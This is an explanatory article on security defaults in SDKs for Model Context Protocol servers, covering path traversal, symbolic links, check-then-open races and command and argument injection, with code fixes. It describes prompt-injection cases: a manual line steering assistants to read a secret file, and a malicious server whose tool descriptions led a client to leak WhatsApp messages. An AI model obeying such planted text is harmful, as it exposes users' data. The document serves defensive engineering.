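# Security defaults in software development kits that expose tools to AI agents

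## What these software kits do and where untrusted input enters

A software development kit (SDK) is a library that supplies the common parts of a particular kind of program. The SDKs covered here are for developers who want an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software, to read files, run programs or call online services. The developer writes ordinary functions, and the SDK turns them into tools that a model can call. It lists the tools for the AI application, unpacks the arguments of each call and sends back the result. Every call passes through the SDK before it reaches the developer's code, so the SDK is an obvious place to check input. Developers and security researchers disagree about how much of that checking the SDK should do by default.

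The main case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services.

### The parts of MCP and the people who maintain it

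The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. The server is a program that offers tools and resources. A tool is a function, such as a database query, that the model can call with arguments. A resource is data, such as the contents of a file, that a client reads by its address (URI).

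Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard transports, or ways for a client and server to connect. Both carry the same messages, but they differ in who can send something to the server. Under the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine and the two communicate over standard input and output, so the server normally receives messages only from the program that launched it. Whether the SDK should restrict the launch command is a separate dispute. Under Streamable HTTP, each message is a web request to a single address. Such a server typically has many clients, and anyone who can reach the address can try to send it a call.

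Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. MCP had over 97 million monthly SDK downloads and 10,000 active servers, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so a single default setting can end up in many programs. Individuals, not companies, hold seats in the project. According to its governance page, two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, make final decisions, a group of core maintainers steers the specification, and each SDK's maintainers decide about their own library unless the core group overrules them.

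Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* lists ten official libraries in three tiers, with those for TypeScript, Python, C# and Go in the top one. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets eight requirements, which cover areas such as test results, documentation and repair times. A top-tier SDK must pass every applicable conformance test and fix serious vulnerabilities (7.0 or more on the ten-point CVSS severity scale) within seven days. None of the eight requirements sets a minimum for the protections an SDK applies by default. A weak default therefore counts against an SDK only once the maintainers accept that it is a vulnerability, which is often disputed.

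### A small server that reads manuals

The following server, written for version 2 of the Python SDK, offers two tools. One returns the text of a manual. The other shows a manual's changes over time by calling git, the program many teams use to keep the version history of their files.

```python
import subprocess
from pathlib import Path
from mcp.server import MCPServer

MANUALS = Path("/srv/docs/manuals")
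mcp = MCPServer("Manuals")

@mcp.tool()
def read_manual(path: str) -> str:
    """Return the text of one manual."""
    return (MANUALS / path).read_text()

@mcp.tool()
def manual_history(path: str) -> str:
    """List the recorded changes to one manual."""
    done = subprocess.run(["git", "log", "--oneline", path],
                          cwd=MANUALS, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return done.stdout

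mcp.run(transport="stdio")
```

The server author has written two short functions and nothing about the protocol. From the declaration `path: str`, which marks the parameter as text, the SDK builds an input schema, the machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts. Leaving out some labels, the schema for `read_manual` is:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}},
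 "required": ["path"]}
```

*MCP Python SDK*, the front page of the Model Context Protocol's Python library, promotes how little code a developer has to write. Its example is a complete server in 15 lines, with no schema, no request parsing and "no validation code" for the developer to write. This fits the first design principle on the protocol's architecture page, that servers should be extremely easy to build.

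Both tools in the example work as intended for honest requests. Both are also unsafe, and each for a different reason.

### The route of one tool call

Suppose a user asks the host how to clean a pump's filter. The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request and received the names, descriptions and schemas of the two tools, which the host has added to the model's context. That context also contains the conversation, but it doesn't contain the functions' code or anything from the server's disk except what earlier results have revealed.

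The model's output contains a request to call `read_manual` with the path `pumps/p200.md`. The host picks this request out of the output. It holds the whole conversation, so it could compare the call with what the user wanted, and it can show the arguments to the user and wait for approval. But it cannot tell what the server will do with the string, since a tool's description is only text that the server author supplied. The client then sends the call, here without its envelope:

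```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_manual",
            "arguments": {"path": "pumps/p200.md"}}}
```

On the server, the SDK parses the message, finds the function it names, checks the arguments against the declared types and runs the function. The declared type specifies only that the value should be text, not that the text is a file path. The SDK also can't detect that `/srv/docs/manuals` is a boundary, because that limit appears only in the body of the author's function, which the SDK runs without analysing.

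The `read_manual` function has the directory, and its author knows what the tool is for, but the function does not receive the reason for a call, so it cannot distinguish a call the user wanted from one a stranger provoked. The protocol's architecture keeps the full conversation with the host, on the principle that a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. The July 2026 revision of MCP also removed sessions, so each request arrives on its own.

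The result returns by the same route and enters the conversation, which the model reads before it writes the next call.

So no single party has all the facts needed to judge an argument. The host has the user's request, and the server author has the directory. The SDK has neither, but it handles every call to every tool, including tools whose authors gave no thought to security.

### Why arguments from a model count as untrusted

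Calls from the user's own assistant are still untrusted input, because the model's output depends on everything it has read. Prompt injection is text in that material that steers the model into actions its user did not ask for. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), describes how attackers hide instructions in documents, emails or tool outputs, which then shape the calls that reach a server. The manuals server could deliver the attack itself. If a supplier's manual contains a line telling AI assistants to consult `../../secret.txt` before answering, a first call to `read_manual` puts that line before the model, which may then make a second call requesting that file.

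The text can also come from a different server. The NSA paper describes a demonstration, which it credits to the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a client was connected to both a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval, and this did not require compromising the trusted server. To avoid suspicion, the malicious server provided a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use.

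Untrusted input sometimes reaches a tool without going through a model. The NSA notes that MCP makes authorization optional, and an attacker who takes over a session can pose as a legitimate client. The agency also reports that attackers have run arbitrary commands by sending malformed messages to open-source MCP agents, because simple tools executed the parameters without sanitizing them. The risk is greatest for servers that listen on a network.

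Harmful input can also come from a model's own mistakes. Gaire and colleagues point out that a model that invents a tool's parameters can cause a breach with no attacker present, for example by sending private data to a public log. Technical documents are full of relative links, so a model using the manuals server may follow one such as `../../shared/safety.md` and request a file outside the directory.

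The server cannot tell these cases apart, so any check has to examine the value, not the presumed intention behind it. This applies even to strings that the server issued. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, discusses a server that creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier that the model must supply in later calls. If the server authenticates its users, it should check on each call that the caller may use that basket, because the identifier does not prove who holds it.

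User approval catches some bad calls. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them. The NSA found that some implementations do not support codifying such approvals. Even an attentive user may not know whether `../../shared/safety.md` is inside the permitted directory.

An author can also keep the model from setting some arguments. In version 2 of the Python SDK, a parameter annotated with `Resolve` gets its value from a function the author writes and is hidden from the model, according to Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2*. This suits an account number or a user's confirmation, but it does little for `read_manual`, because the model has to choose the file.

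### What an input schema can check

If the model sends the number 7 as the path, the SDK refuses the call before the author's function runs. Under the specification, a server should report such an input error inside the tool's result, where the model can read it and try again. Strict checks therefore cost less here than in much other software, because the caller can often adapt to a refusal by itself. (A model that is following an attacker's instructions can adapt too.)

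If the model sends `../../secret.txt`, the SDK passes it on because the schema requires only a string. The function then joins it to the directory to give `/srv/docs/manuals/../../secret.txt`. Each `..` means "one directory up", so the operating system opens `/srv/secret.txt`. Using a crafted path to reach a file outside the intended directory is called path traversal. The second tool has a further weakness, because git treats a value that begins with a hyphen as an option rather than a file name.

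A schema can be stricter than this one. JSON Schema, the notation that MCP uses, lets an author list the permitted values or give a pattern that a string must match. A pattern that allows only letters, digits and the ending `.md` would stop `../../secret.txt`, but the author has to add it, because the declaration `path: str` produces no pattern. A pattern also checks only the characters in a string. A file called `guide.md` may be a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file elsewhere on the disk, and no schema can detect that. The NSA paper recommends checking data against expected ranges and the context in which the server will use it, as well as against a schema. It gives the example of a tool that interprets mathematics, where an attacker manipulates a side parameter called "context" to make the tool read or write files while the mathematical input and output look valid.

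An author cannot always rely on the schema check, either. The Python SDK has a low-level server class for developers who want direct control over messages. In version 1, this class checked the arguments against the schema before the author's code ran. In version 2, the schema is "advertised but never applied", according to the SDK's documentation. Servers built on the high-level class, like the example, are unaffected. Authors who move a low-level server to version 2 have to rewrite its handlers, but they can do so without restoring the check.

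### Four strengths of protection

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires servers to validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. It does not define adequate validation for a path, a web address or an argument to git. Nor does it specify how to divide this work between the SDK and the author's code, which are both part of the server. An SDK that checks only types is therefore arguably as compatible with a compliant server as one that confines every path. Overall, the NSA concludes that MCP's security depends more on the discipline of implementers than on guarantees in the protocol.

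What an SDK can add to that one line comes in four strengths.

| Protection | If the author does nothing | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always enforced | The check runs | A legitimate use that the check forbids has no way through |
| On, with an opt-out | The check runs | An author switches it off to get past an error |
| A helper the author must call | No check runs | The author forgets the call in one tool, or never hears of the helper |
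| Written advice | No check runs | The author does not read it, or writes a faulty check |

The first two rows are secure defaults, protections that apply when the developer configures nothing. The type check in the high-level Python class comes close to the first row, because an author can avoid it only by declaring a parameter loosely or moving to the low-level class. The same SDK's rejection of path traversal in resource addresses belongs in the second row. A library function that resolves a path and confirms that it lies inside a given directory would be a helper, and it would protect `read_manual` only if the author called it there. The specification's "MUST" belongs in the bottom row because no code runs as a result of it.

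An SDK can move a protection up the table only if it has the information that protection requires. To refuse `../../secret.txt` by default, it needs an indication that the string is a file path and a specified directory that the path must stay within. The parameter declaration `path: str` provides neither. For other protections, such as restricting the network address on which a server listens, the SDK sets the value itself and has all the information it needs.

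The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, covers insecure defaults in its entry CWE-1188. The entry applies when a product starts with an unsafe setting that an administrator is supposed to change. The NSA paper cites other entries, CWE-77, 78, 94 and 95, for flaws that let attackers run commands or code. Those flaws are mistakes in how a program handles its input, whereas a server author can inherit an insecure default from the SDK without writing any faulty code. CWE-1188 fits a server that accepts connections from the whole network by default. It fits `read_manual` less well, because there the SDK only passes on a string and sets no unsafe value. Whether that counts as a flaw in the SDK depends on what one thinks an SDK should do for its users.

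## How an SDK can keep file paths inside a directory

The manuals server is unsafe because no code compares the finished path with `/srv/docs/manuals`. An SDK can check the string for signs of path traversal without knowing the directory. It can also offer a function that takes the directory from the author and works out where the file really is. Version 2 of the Python SDK has both. It applies the string checks by default, but only to resource addresses, and the author has to call the function.

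### From an address to a function call

To offer the manuals as resources as well as through a tool, the author adds one function with the same body as `read_manual`:

```python
@mcp.resource("manuals://{+path}")
def manual_page(path: str) -> str:
    """One manual, read by its address."""
    return (MANUALS / path).read_text()
```

The text in quotation marks is a URI template, an address pattern in which braces mark the variable part. A plain `{path}` would match only up to the first slash. The plus sign allows slashes, so a request for `manuals://pumps/p200.md` calls the function with `pumps/p200.md`.

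When a request arrives, the SDK compares the address with the registered templates and extracts the variable part. It then decodes this value, because an address can write any character as a percent sign and a two-digit code (`%2F` is a slash and `%2E` a full stop). According to Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety*, the SDK then refuses any value that uses `..` to leave its starting directory, looks like an absolute path, or contains a null byte (the character with code zero). Because it checks the value after decoding, it refuses `../etc`, `..%2Fetc` and `%2E%2E/etc` alike.

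A refusal also ends the search for a matching template, so that a value refused by one template can't reach a more permissive one further down the list. The author's function never runs, and the client receives error -32602, "Unknown resource", as it would for an address that matches nothing. The error gives an attacker very little information, but it also gives a developer whose legitimate address has failed no sign that a security check was the cause.

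Version 1 had no such checks. yarlpattern's *Replace MCP resource URI templates* reproduces the matcher from before the rewrite. That matcher turned each placeholder into a regular expression that accepted any characters except a slash, and it decoded the value only after matching. With the template `manuals://{path}`, it rejected `manuals://../../secret.txt` only because the variable part contains slashes. It accepted `manuals://..%2F..%2Fsecret.txt`, where those slashes are encoded, so the function received `../../secret.txt`.

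maxisbey (2026), in *feat*, the pull request (proposed code change) behind the new checks, cited encoded slashes as a known concern for resources that read files. An early draft went further than the final version. It rejected any plain `{name}` value that turned out to contain a slash or another reserved character after decoding. maxisbey removed this rule because it also rejected legitimate values such as `a&b`, because no other MCP SDK had it, and because the specification's own example, `file:///{path}`, needs values with several segments. The path checks still stop `..%2Fetc%2Fpasswd`, so the looser matcher did not reopen that attack.

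The SDK decodes each value only once. If a client sends `..%252Fsecret.txt`, the SDK turns `%25` into a percent sign, and the result, `..%2Fsecret.txt`, passes the checks. That is correct if the function uses the value unchanged. If the function decodes the value again, it gets `../secret.txt` after the checks have finished. *Building Secure MCP Servers*, a guide from the security company Snyk, includes a sample of vulnerable code that calls a decoding function inside the resource handler. The sample uses the TypeScript SDK, but a developer who did the same in Python would undo part of the protection.

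### What the string checks accept and refuse

In the source code of Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, the function `contains_path_traversal` splits the value at every slash and backslash and counts depth from zero. An ordinary name adds one, `..` subtracts one, and empty parts and single dots don't change the count. If the count falls below zero, the path leads above its starting point and the SDK refuses it.

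| Value | What the checks find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `a/../b` | Depth goes 1, 0, 1 | Accepted |
| `a/../../b` | Depth goes 1, 0, −1 | Refused |
| `v1.0..v2.0` | A single name, so depth is 1 | Accepted |
| `x:y` | A letter followed by a colon | Refused |
| `..` plus a null byte | A null byte | Refused |

The Model Context Protocol code accepts the path `a/../b` because `a/..` leads back to the starting directory. The protocol's *Migration Guide* suggests a stricter rule, in which any `..` between slashes causes a refusal.

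The check accepts `v1.0..v2.0` because the two dots are only part of a longer name. A check that only searched for two dots would reject it, along with git ranges such as `HEAD~3..HEAD`. This distinction is easy to miss, and maxisbey first used a git range to show why an author might need to switch the checks off, then replaced the example because the check already accepted it.

The SDK rejects a harmless identifier like `x:y` because it has the same form as the Windows path `C:foo`. On Windows, `C:foo` means the file `foo` in the current directory of drive C, and joining it to a base directory on another drive discards the base. The SDK rejects both strings even on Linux, where `x:y` is a valid file name.

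The null-byte check catches a case that the depth counter misses. The address `..%00` decodes to two dots followed by a null byte. Since this is not equal to `..`, the counter treats it as an ordinary name. Python raises an error when it tries to open such a path, but a function might also pass the value to a log or another program.

### Why the author still has to name the directory

Model Context Protocol calls these checks "a heuristic pre-filter". Like a schema pattern, they miss anything that depends on the directory or the contents of the disk.

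Symbolic links are the clearest case. Suppose `/srv/docs/manuals/pumps` is a link to `/opt/supplier/pumps`, and a client asks for `pumps/../prices.txt`. The counter goes 1, 0, 1 and accepts the value. But the operating system follows the link before it applies the `..`, so it goes up from `/opt/supplier/pumps` and opens `/opt/supplier/prices.txt`. A link to a single file outside the directory exposes that file without any `..`. An attacker can plant a link without an account on the machine, since a git repository or an archive of a supplier's manuals can contain links.

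The author's own code can also cause an escape. If the function concatenated the strings as `str(MANUALS) + path`, the value `-drafts/p300.md` would give `/srv/docs/manuals-drafts/p300.md`, a file in a neighbouring directory. The value itself contains nothing suspicious, so a check can catch this escape only if it takes the directory into account.

The remedy is a containment check, which finds the real location of the file and confirms that it lies inside the allowed directory. The SDK's version is `safe_join`. Shortened, and with simpler variable names, it works like this:

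```python
def safe_join(base, *parts):
    root = Path(base).resolve()
    for part in parts:
        if "\0" in part or is_absolute_path(part):
            raise PathEscapeError(part)
    found = root.joinpath(*parts).resolve()
    if not found.is_relative_to(root):
        raise PathEscapeError(found)
    return found
```

The first line converts the allowed directory to a full path and replaces every symbolic link with its target. Without this step, if the directory were itself a link, the later check would compare two paths in different forms.

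The loop rejects null bytes and absolute paths. In Python, joining `/data` and `/etc/passwd` with the path operator gives `/etc/passwd`, because the operator discards the left-hand path without an error when the right-hand path is absolute.

The next line joins the parts to the directory and resolves the result the same way, following links and applying each `..` as the operating system would. The result is `/srv/secret.txt` for `../../secret.txt`, and `/opt/supplier/prices.txt` for `pumps/../prices.txt` in the example above. If the file does not exist yet, Python resolves as much of the path as it can, so the line also works for tools that create files.

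`is_relative_to` then compares the paths one component at a time, so `/srv/docs/manuals-drafts` does not count as inside `/srv/docs/manuals`, even though it starts with the same characters. If the path passes, `safe_join` returns the resolved path, which the author should then open. Opening the original string instead loses part of the benefit of the check.

Fixing the manuals server takes one line, `return safe_join(MANUALS, path).read_text()`, and an import. However, `safe_join` only checks whether a file is inside the directory. The manuals are under version control, so the directory may contain `.git/config`, which sometimes holds a password for the remote repository. `safe_join` would return that path. An author who wants to publish only the manuals needs another rule, such as an allowlist of file extensions.

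### The gap between checking and opening

`safe_join` checks a path and returns it, and the author's code opens the file afterwards. Between those two steps, someone who can change the directory could replace a file or folder with a symbolic link, and the program would follow the link even if it leads outside the directory. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. The Go Blog warns that any program that resolves links first and opens the file later has the same weakness.

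The danger depends on who can write to the directory. On a personal machine with a fixed set of manuals, anyone able to swap files at the right moment could probably read the secret file directly. The race matters more when several users share a directory, or when the server has wider permissions than the attacker. It can also arise inside one server if another of its tools can move files or create links. Version 1 ran synchronous functions one at a time, but version 2 runs them on worker threads, according to Model Context Protocol, so two calls can overlap.

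For directories that may change during a call, Model Context Protocol recommends opening the file with the `O_NOFOLLOW` flag or using the platform's own means of confining paths. `O_NOFOLLOW` is the weaker option because it makes the operating system refuse a link only if it is the last name in the path. If an attacker replaces the folder `manuals/pumps` with a link just before the program opens `manuals/pumps/p200.md`, the system will still follow that link.

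The operating system can also close the gap between checking a path and opening it, by doing both in one operation. Linux has had a system call for this, `openat2`, since version 5.6 in 2020. The program opens the permitted directory once, keeps a handle to it, and opens files relative to that handle, with a flag that sets how the kernel treats paths leading outside the directory. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel rejects any such path, including one that leads out through a link. With `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, it treats the directory as the top of the file system, so a link to `/etc/passwd` leads to `etc/passwd` inside the directory.

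Go 1.24 added a more portable version, the `os.Root` type. On Unix systems, the library goes down the path one name at a time, keeps each directory open and resolves symbolic links itself. It follows links that stay inside the root directory and returns an error for links that leave it. Swapping a directory partway through doesn't help an attacker, because the library continues from the one it already has open. Neither interface can detect a hard link, which is a second name for the same file and has no target to resolve.

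An SDK could therefore close the timing gap by giving the author an open file or its contents instead of a path. This approach is less portable, because `openat2` exists only on Linux and a library that must also run on Windows and macOS needs a different method for each system. `safe_join` works on all three with a few lines of ordinary Python, but it leaves the author to close the timing gap.

### Which inputs the default covers

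The string checks apply to the values that the high-level `MCPServer` class extracts from resource addresses, but tools have no comparable checks. According to Model Context Protocol, the change to the high-level functions between versions is one optional `security=` setting on `@mcp.resource()`, so `read_manual` still gets only the type check.

On the low-level server class, authors have to check paths themselves for resources too. They can use the same template matcher, which decodes the values and returns them without path checks, and then call `contains_path_traversal` and `is_absolute_path`. The documentation's example calls both functions but doesn't check for null bytes, so code copied from it checks slightly less than the high-level default does. The omission is harmless in the example because the function looks up the value in a small in-memory table and never opens a file.

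The bad path `../../secret.txt` therefore produces a different result on each route, assuming that every function joins the path to `MANUALS` without checking it.

| Route in version 2 | What the SDK checks first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resource on the high-level server | Traversal, absolute paths, null bytes | "Unknown resource" |
| Resource on the low-level server | Nothing about paths | The function opens `/srv/secret.txt` |
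| Tool on the high-level server | The input schema | The function opens `/srv/secret.txt` |
| Tool on the low-level server | Nothing | The function opens `/srv/secret.txt` |

This coverage doesn't match the risk very well, because the default protects resources, which the model has less control over than tools. Model Context Protocol's *Resources*, the TypeScript SDK's guide, describes resources as application-controlled and tools as model-controlled. The host application decides which resource to read, while the model chooses a tool's arguments, which a prompt injection can influence most directly.

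The SDK treats resource addresses and tool arguments differently for a practical reason. Developers often use resource addresses for things that look like paths, so refusing a suspicious one rarely causes problems. A tool's text argument may be a search query, a paragraph to translate or source code, and refusing every string that starts with a slash or contains `../../` would break many legitimate tools. A parameter type that specified the directory would give the SDK everything `safe_join` needs. Version 2 already has annotations of this kind, such as `Resolve`, but its documented path policy covers only resources.

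The error text from `safe_join` contains the resolved target and the base directory. If a tool returns that text to the model, the model and anyone steering it may learn where the server keeps its files. The default refusal for resources avoids this by reporting only an unknown resource.

### Switching the checks off

Some resources legitimately take values that the checks refuse. Model Context Protocol's example is a tool for importing product catalogues that receives an absolute path on purpose. An author can deal with this in several ways:

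```python
# One parameter of one resource, no checks at all
security=ResourceSecurity(exempt_params={"source"})

# One resource, absolute paths allowed, other checks kept
security=ResourceSecurity(reject_absolute_paths=False)

# Every resource on the server, ".." allowed
MCPServer("Manuals",
    resource_security=ResourceSecurity(reject_path_traversal=False))
```

For an identifier like `x:y`, the documentation recommends exempting the parameter, which lets the identifier through but also turns off the `..` and null-byte checks for that parameter. Allowing absolute paths on that one resource would also let the identifier through, while keeping the other checks. The server-wide setting is the riskiest because it also applies to resources added later, perhaps by someone who doesn't know about it.

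Turning off the default checks is least dangerous when the function uses `safe_join`, which runs its own checks regardless of these settings. If an author relies only on the default checks, turning them off leaves the function's file paths unchecked.

### How the other SDKs divide the work

Most of the other official SDKs pass the value to the author's function and leave the author to check it. maxisbey found in March 2026 that the Kotlin and C# libraries decode the value without rejecting anything, and that their documentation makes the handler responsible for validation. According to Model Context Protocol, the Ruby SDK supports only plain `{variable}` templates and treats `{+path}` as literal text. A Ruby author therefore can't use `{+path}` to declare a parameter that accepts slashes, but this is a limit of the template language, not a security policy.

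The TypeScript guide warns against passing a template variable to the file system unchecked and gives a sample check. The sample joins the value to the permitted directory, calls `realpath` to follow every link, and confirms that the result begins with the directory's name and a separator. The check uses the same idea as `safe_join`, but the library doesn't include it as a function, so every author has to copy it correctly from the guide. The sample resolves links in the requested file's path but not in the permitted directory's, so if that directory is itself a link, the two never match and the server refuses every request. This failure is safe, but an annoyed author might delete the check.

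Go's developers tried a different design in 2025. Go's *internal/mcp*, a code change to the prototype that grew into the official Go SDK, added a resource handler called `FileResourceHandler`. The server author supplies the directory when registering the resource, and the library reads the files. For each request, the handler turns the address into a local path, refuses it if it leaves the directory, and opens the file through `os.OpenRoot`. The server author never handles the path, so they can't forget to check it, and there is no gap between checking the path and opening the file.

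The prototype also had weaknesses. When built with a Go release older than 1.24, it caught `..` but did not protect against symbolic links. The developers skipped its file tests on Windows, with a note to fix them later. The handler also requested the client's "roots", a list of directories the client wants servers to work in, and refused files outside them if the list was not empty. This check could only narrow access within the author's directory, and it was never a firm limit, because the Model Context Protocol describes roots as guidance rather than access control. The protocol's July 2026 revision deprecated roots.

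The current Go documentation does not present this handler as the way to serve files. In Model Context Protocol's *Support for MCP server features*, a handler written by the server developer receives the address and returns the contents. The SDK ensures that the address matches a registered resource or template, but the guide does not describe a path check. For tools, Go's typed `AddTool` function validates arguments against the schema, much as the high-level Python class does.

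Some unofficial libraries have adopted the Python policy. FastMCP, a separate Python library, has its own `ResourceSecurity` setting, which a template inherits from its server. FastMCP's *template* shows that an author can turn off the screening for one template by changing this setting to `None`. *Resources*, a guide to the Elixir library FastestMCP, lists nearly identical default checks and states that they don't resolve symbolic links, inspect files or provide a sandbox.

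### When authors write the check themselves

Leaving path checks to tool authors works only if they can write correct ones, and MCP's reference filesystem server suggests that this is hard. The project published the server as an example for other developers, and restricting file access to allowed directories was a central part of its purpose. Its author wrote the check with some care, but in 2025 Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate reported two ways around it.

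In CVE-2025-53110, the server compared paths as text, checking only whether the requested path began with the name of an allowed directory. If `/srv/docs/manuals` was allowed, the server also allowed `/srv/docs/manuals-drafts/p300.md`, which begins with the same text. The fix is to add a separator to the end of the directory's name before comparing. A filesystem server written in Go and listed in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* does this so that `/tmp/foo` does not match `/tmp/foobar`, according to a comment in its code.

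CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links, and the mistake was harder to see. The server resolved links and raised an error when one led outside the allowed directories. But the code that caught this error also handled paths that could not be resolved because the file did not exist yet. In both cases, it checked only whether the parent folder of the requested path was allowed, and if so returned the original path. A link inside an allowed directory passed this check, so the server accepted it even when it led outside. Since the server could also write files, Beber was able to run code by writing a file that macOS uses to start programs at login. The maintainers fixed both flaws in release 2025.7.1.

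Snyk describes a similar mistake in the documentation server of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. In both servers, the check gave the right result, but later code ignored it. Mastra's function compared the path with the base directory, logged a traversal attempt and returned "not found". The calling code treated this as an ordinary missing file and searched for similar folders using the same rejected path. The server then listed the contents of directories outside the base directory.

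Published advice can also be incomplete. Snyk's recommended replacement avoids the prefix mistake and throws an error at once, but it normalizes the path only as text and doesn't resolve links, so a link inside the directory would still lead out. Snyk also slightly overstates its example of the original problem, because the vulnerable handler adds `.yaml` to the name and the attack shown would request `/etc/passwd.yaml`, not the password file. A user's *Security Report* on another filesystem server describes an attack that affected all 14 of its tools, in which the attacker replaces a harmless file with a link between the check and the read. Because that server didn't resolve links at all, the attacker could place the link in advance, without having to time the swap.

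The Python SDK's default checks would not have caught any of these mistakes, even if the servers had used that SDK. The filesystem server's flaws were in tools, which the policy does not cover, and its tools accept absolute paths by design. `safe_join` would have prevented both flaws because it compares whole folder names and handles new and existing files the same way. The TypeScript sample is less helpful because its call to `realpath` fails when the file does not exist. That is fine for reading, but an author who adapts the sample for a tool that creates files has to add a special case for new ones, which is the part the filesystem server got wrong.

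## Tool arguments that are passed to other programs

The manuals server's second tool, `manual_history`, passes the path to git instead of opening a file itself. A containment check establishes where a path leads, but git interprets the value by its own rules and may not treat it as a path.

Passing a tool argument to another program can allow two kinds of injection. In command injection, a shell (the program that interprets typed command lines) reads part of the argument as a new command. In argument injection, the called program reads the argument as one of its own options. Developers usually learn to prevent command injection by avoiding the shell, but this does not prevent argument injection.

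### One tool written three ways

The most dangerous version of the tool builds one line of text and gives it to a shell:

```python
subprocess.run(f"git log --oneline {path}", shell=True, cwd=MANUALS)
```

The shell splits the command line at spaces, so git receives the ordinary file name `pump parts.md` as two names. The shell also ends a command at a semicolon and runs any command inside `$(...)`. A malicious value can therefore add a command that runs with all the server's permissions. Snyk's example is a tool that looks up JavaScript packages by inserting a name into an `npm view` command. Snyk also lists three published MCP servers with command injection flaws.

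Putting double quotes around the value doesn't make it safe to pass to a shell, because the shell still runs `$(...)` inside them. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) describes this flaw in a git server that put a branch name between double quotes. Snyk recommends a dedicated escaping library when a developer can't avoid using a shell.

The manuals server uses the second version, a list of arguments:

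```python
subprocess.run(["git", "log", "--oneline", path], cwd=MANUALS)
```

No shell runs here, and each item in the list reaches git as a single argument, so spaces, semicolons and `$(...)` are ordinary characters. But git still treats an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. Several git commands, including `log`, have an option that writes the output to a file, so a tool meant only for reading could overwrite a file. Snyk's corrected `npm view` example has the same gap, because it passes arguments as a list but doesn't check for a leading hyphen.

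The third version checks the value and puts it after a marker:

```python
from mcp.shared.path_security import safe_join

@mcp.tool()
def manual_history(path: str) -> str:
    """List the recorded changes to one manual."""
    manual = safe_join(MANUALS, path)
    done = subprocess.run(
        ["git", "--literal-pathspecs", "log", "--oneline",
         "--", str(manual)],
        cwd=MANUALS, capture_output=True, text=True)
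    return done.stdout
```

`git log` treats everything after the standalone `--` as a path. Without that marker, git may interpret the value as a revision (a branch, tag or commit), so a model that sends a branch name gets the history of the whole branch. `safe_join` also happens to prevent argument injection, because it returns an absolute path, which never begins with a hyphen. The `--literal-pathspecs` option stops git from giving special meaning to characters such as `*` in a path, which it would otherwise do even after the marker.

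| Value from the model | Shell string | Plain list | List with check and marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pump parts.md` | git receives two names | Works | Works |
| A name, a semicolon and a command | The shell runs the command | git finds no such file | git finds no such file |
| A value that begins with a hyphen | git reads an option | git reads an option | git looks for a file of that name |
| `../drafts/p300.md` | git shows the history if the file is in the repository | Same as the shell string | `safe_join` raises an error |

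### Where the marker does not help

The marker `--` works for `manual_history` because the value is a path, but not for a tool that compares two branches. According to Git's manual, `git diff -- HEAD` refers to a file called `HEAD`, not the commit of that name. Because `--` already separates revisions from paths in such commands, git has another marker, `--end-of-options`, to separate options from revisions. A tool's author therefore has to know which marker suits each git command, and other programs have their own conventions.

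An equals sign can attach a value to an option. In `--max-count=20`, git reads whatever follows the sign as the value of `--max-count`.

An argument's value can still be harmful. For example, if a tool copies a repository from an address the model supplies, the start of the address determines how git connects, and some connection methods start other programs. One git server listed on Glama has a function that rejects addresses with disallowed protocols.

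Git can also run commands that aren't in its arguments. A repository's configuration can define filters, which are shell commands that git runs when it stages or checks out certain files. If an attacker can write to that configuration, a `git add` with correct arguments will run the attacker's command.

On Windows, passing arguments as a list can still start a shell, even when the developer has not turned one on. Linux and macOS pass the arguments to the new program as a list, but Windows passes one line of text, so the language's library joins the items with suitable quoting and the new program splits them again. This works for most ordinary programs, but a batch file (`.bat` or `.cmd`) runs under the Windows command shell, which has different rules for quotes and treats characters such as `&` as special. Python's documentation warns about this, and since April 2024 Node.js has refused to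 start a batch file unless the developer explicitly turns the shell on.

This affects common MCP code because the JavaScript tools `npm` and `npx` are batch files on Windows. Model Context Protocol tells Windows users to start `npx` through `cmd /c` for this reason. Snyk's corrected example, which runs `npm` from an argument list, would fail on Windows, and the quickest fix, turning the shell on, brings back the original flaw. Snyk's other suggestion, to query the npm registry over the network, avoids the problem because no second program runs. Git for Windows installs an ordinary program, `git.exe`, so `manual_history` isn't affected.

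### How much an input schema can check

An author can tighten the schema by adding constraints to the function's declaration. In the high-level Python class, a stricter `manual_history` might begin like this:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def manual_history(
    path: Annotated[str, Field(
        max_length=120,
        pattern=r"^[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9_/-]*\.md$")],
    count: Annotated[int, Field(ge=1, le=50)] = 20,
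    style: Literal["oneline", "medium", "full"] = "oneline",
) -> str:
```

The list of permitted styles is the strongest of these constraints because the model can only choose among strings the author wrote. The bounds on `count` are nearly as strong because a whole number can't contain an option or a command. If the model requests 999 entries, the SDK rejects the request with an error that includes the limit, "Input should be less than or equal to 50", as an example from Model Context Protocol shows.

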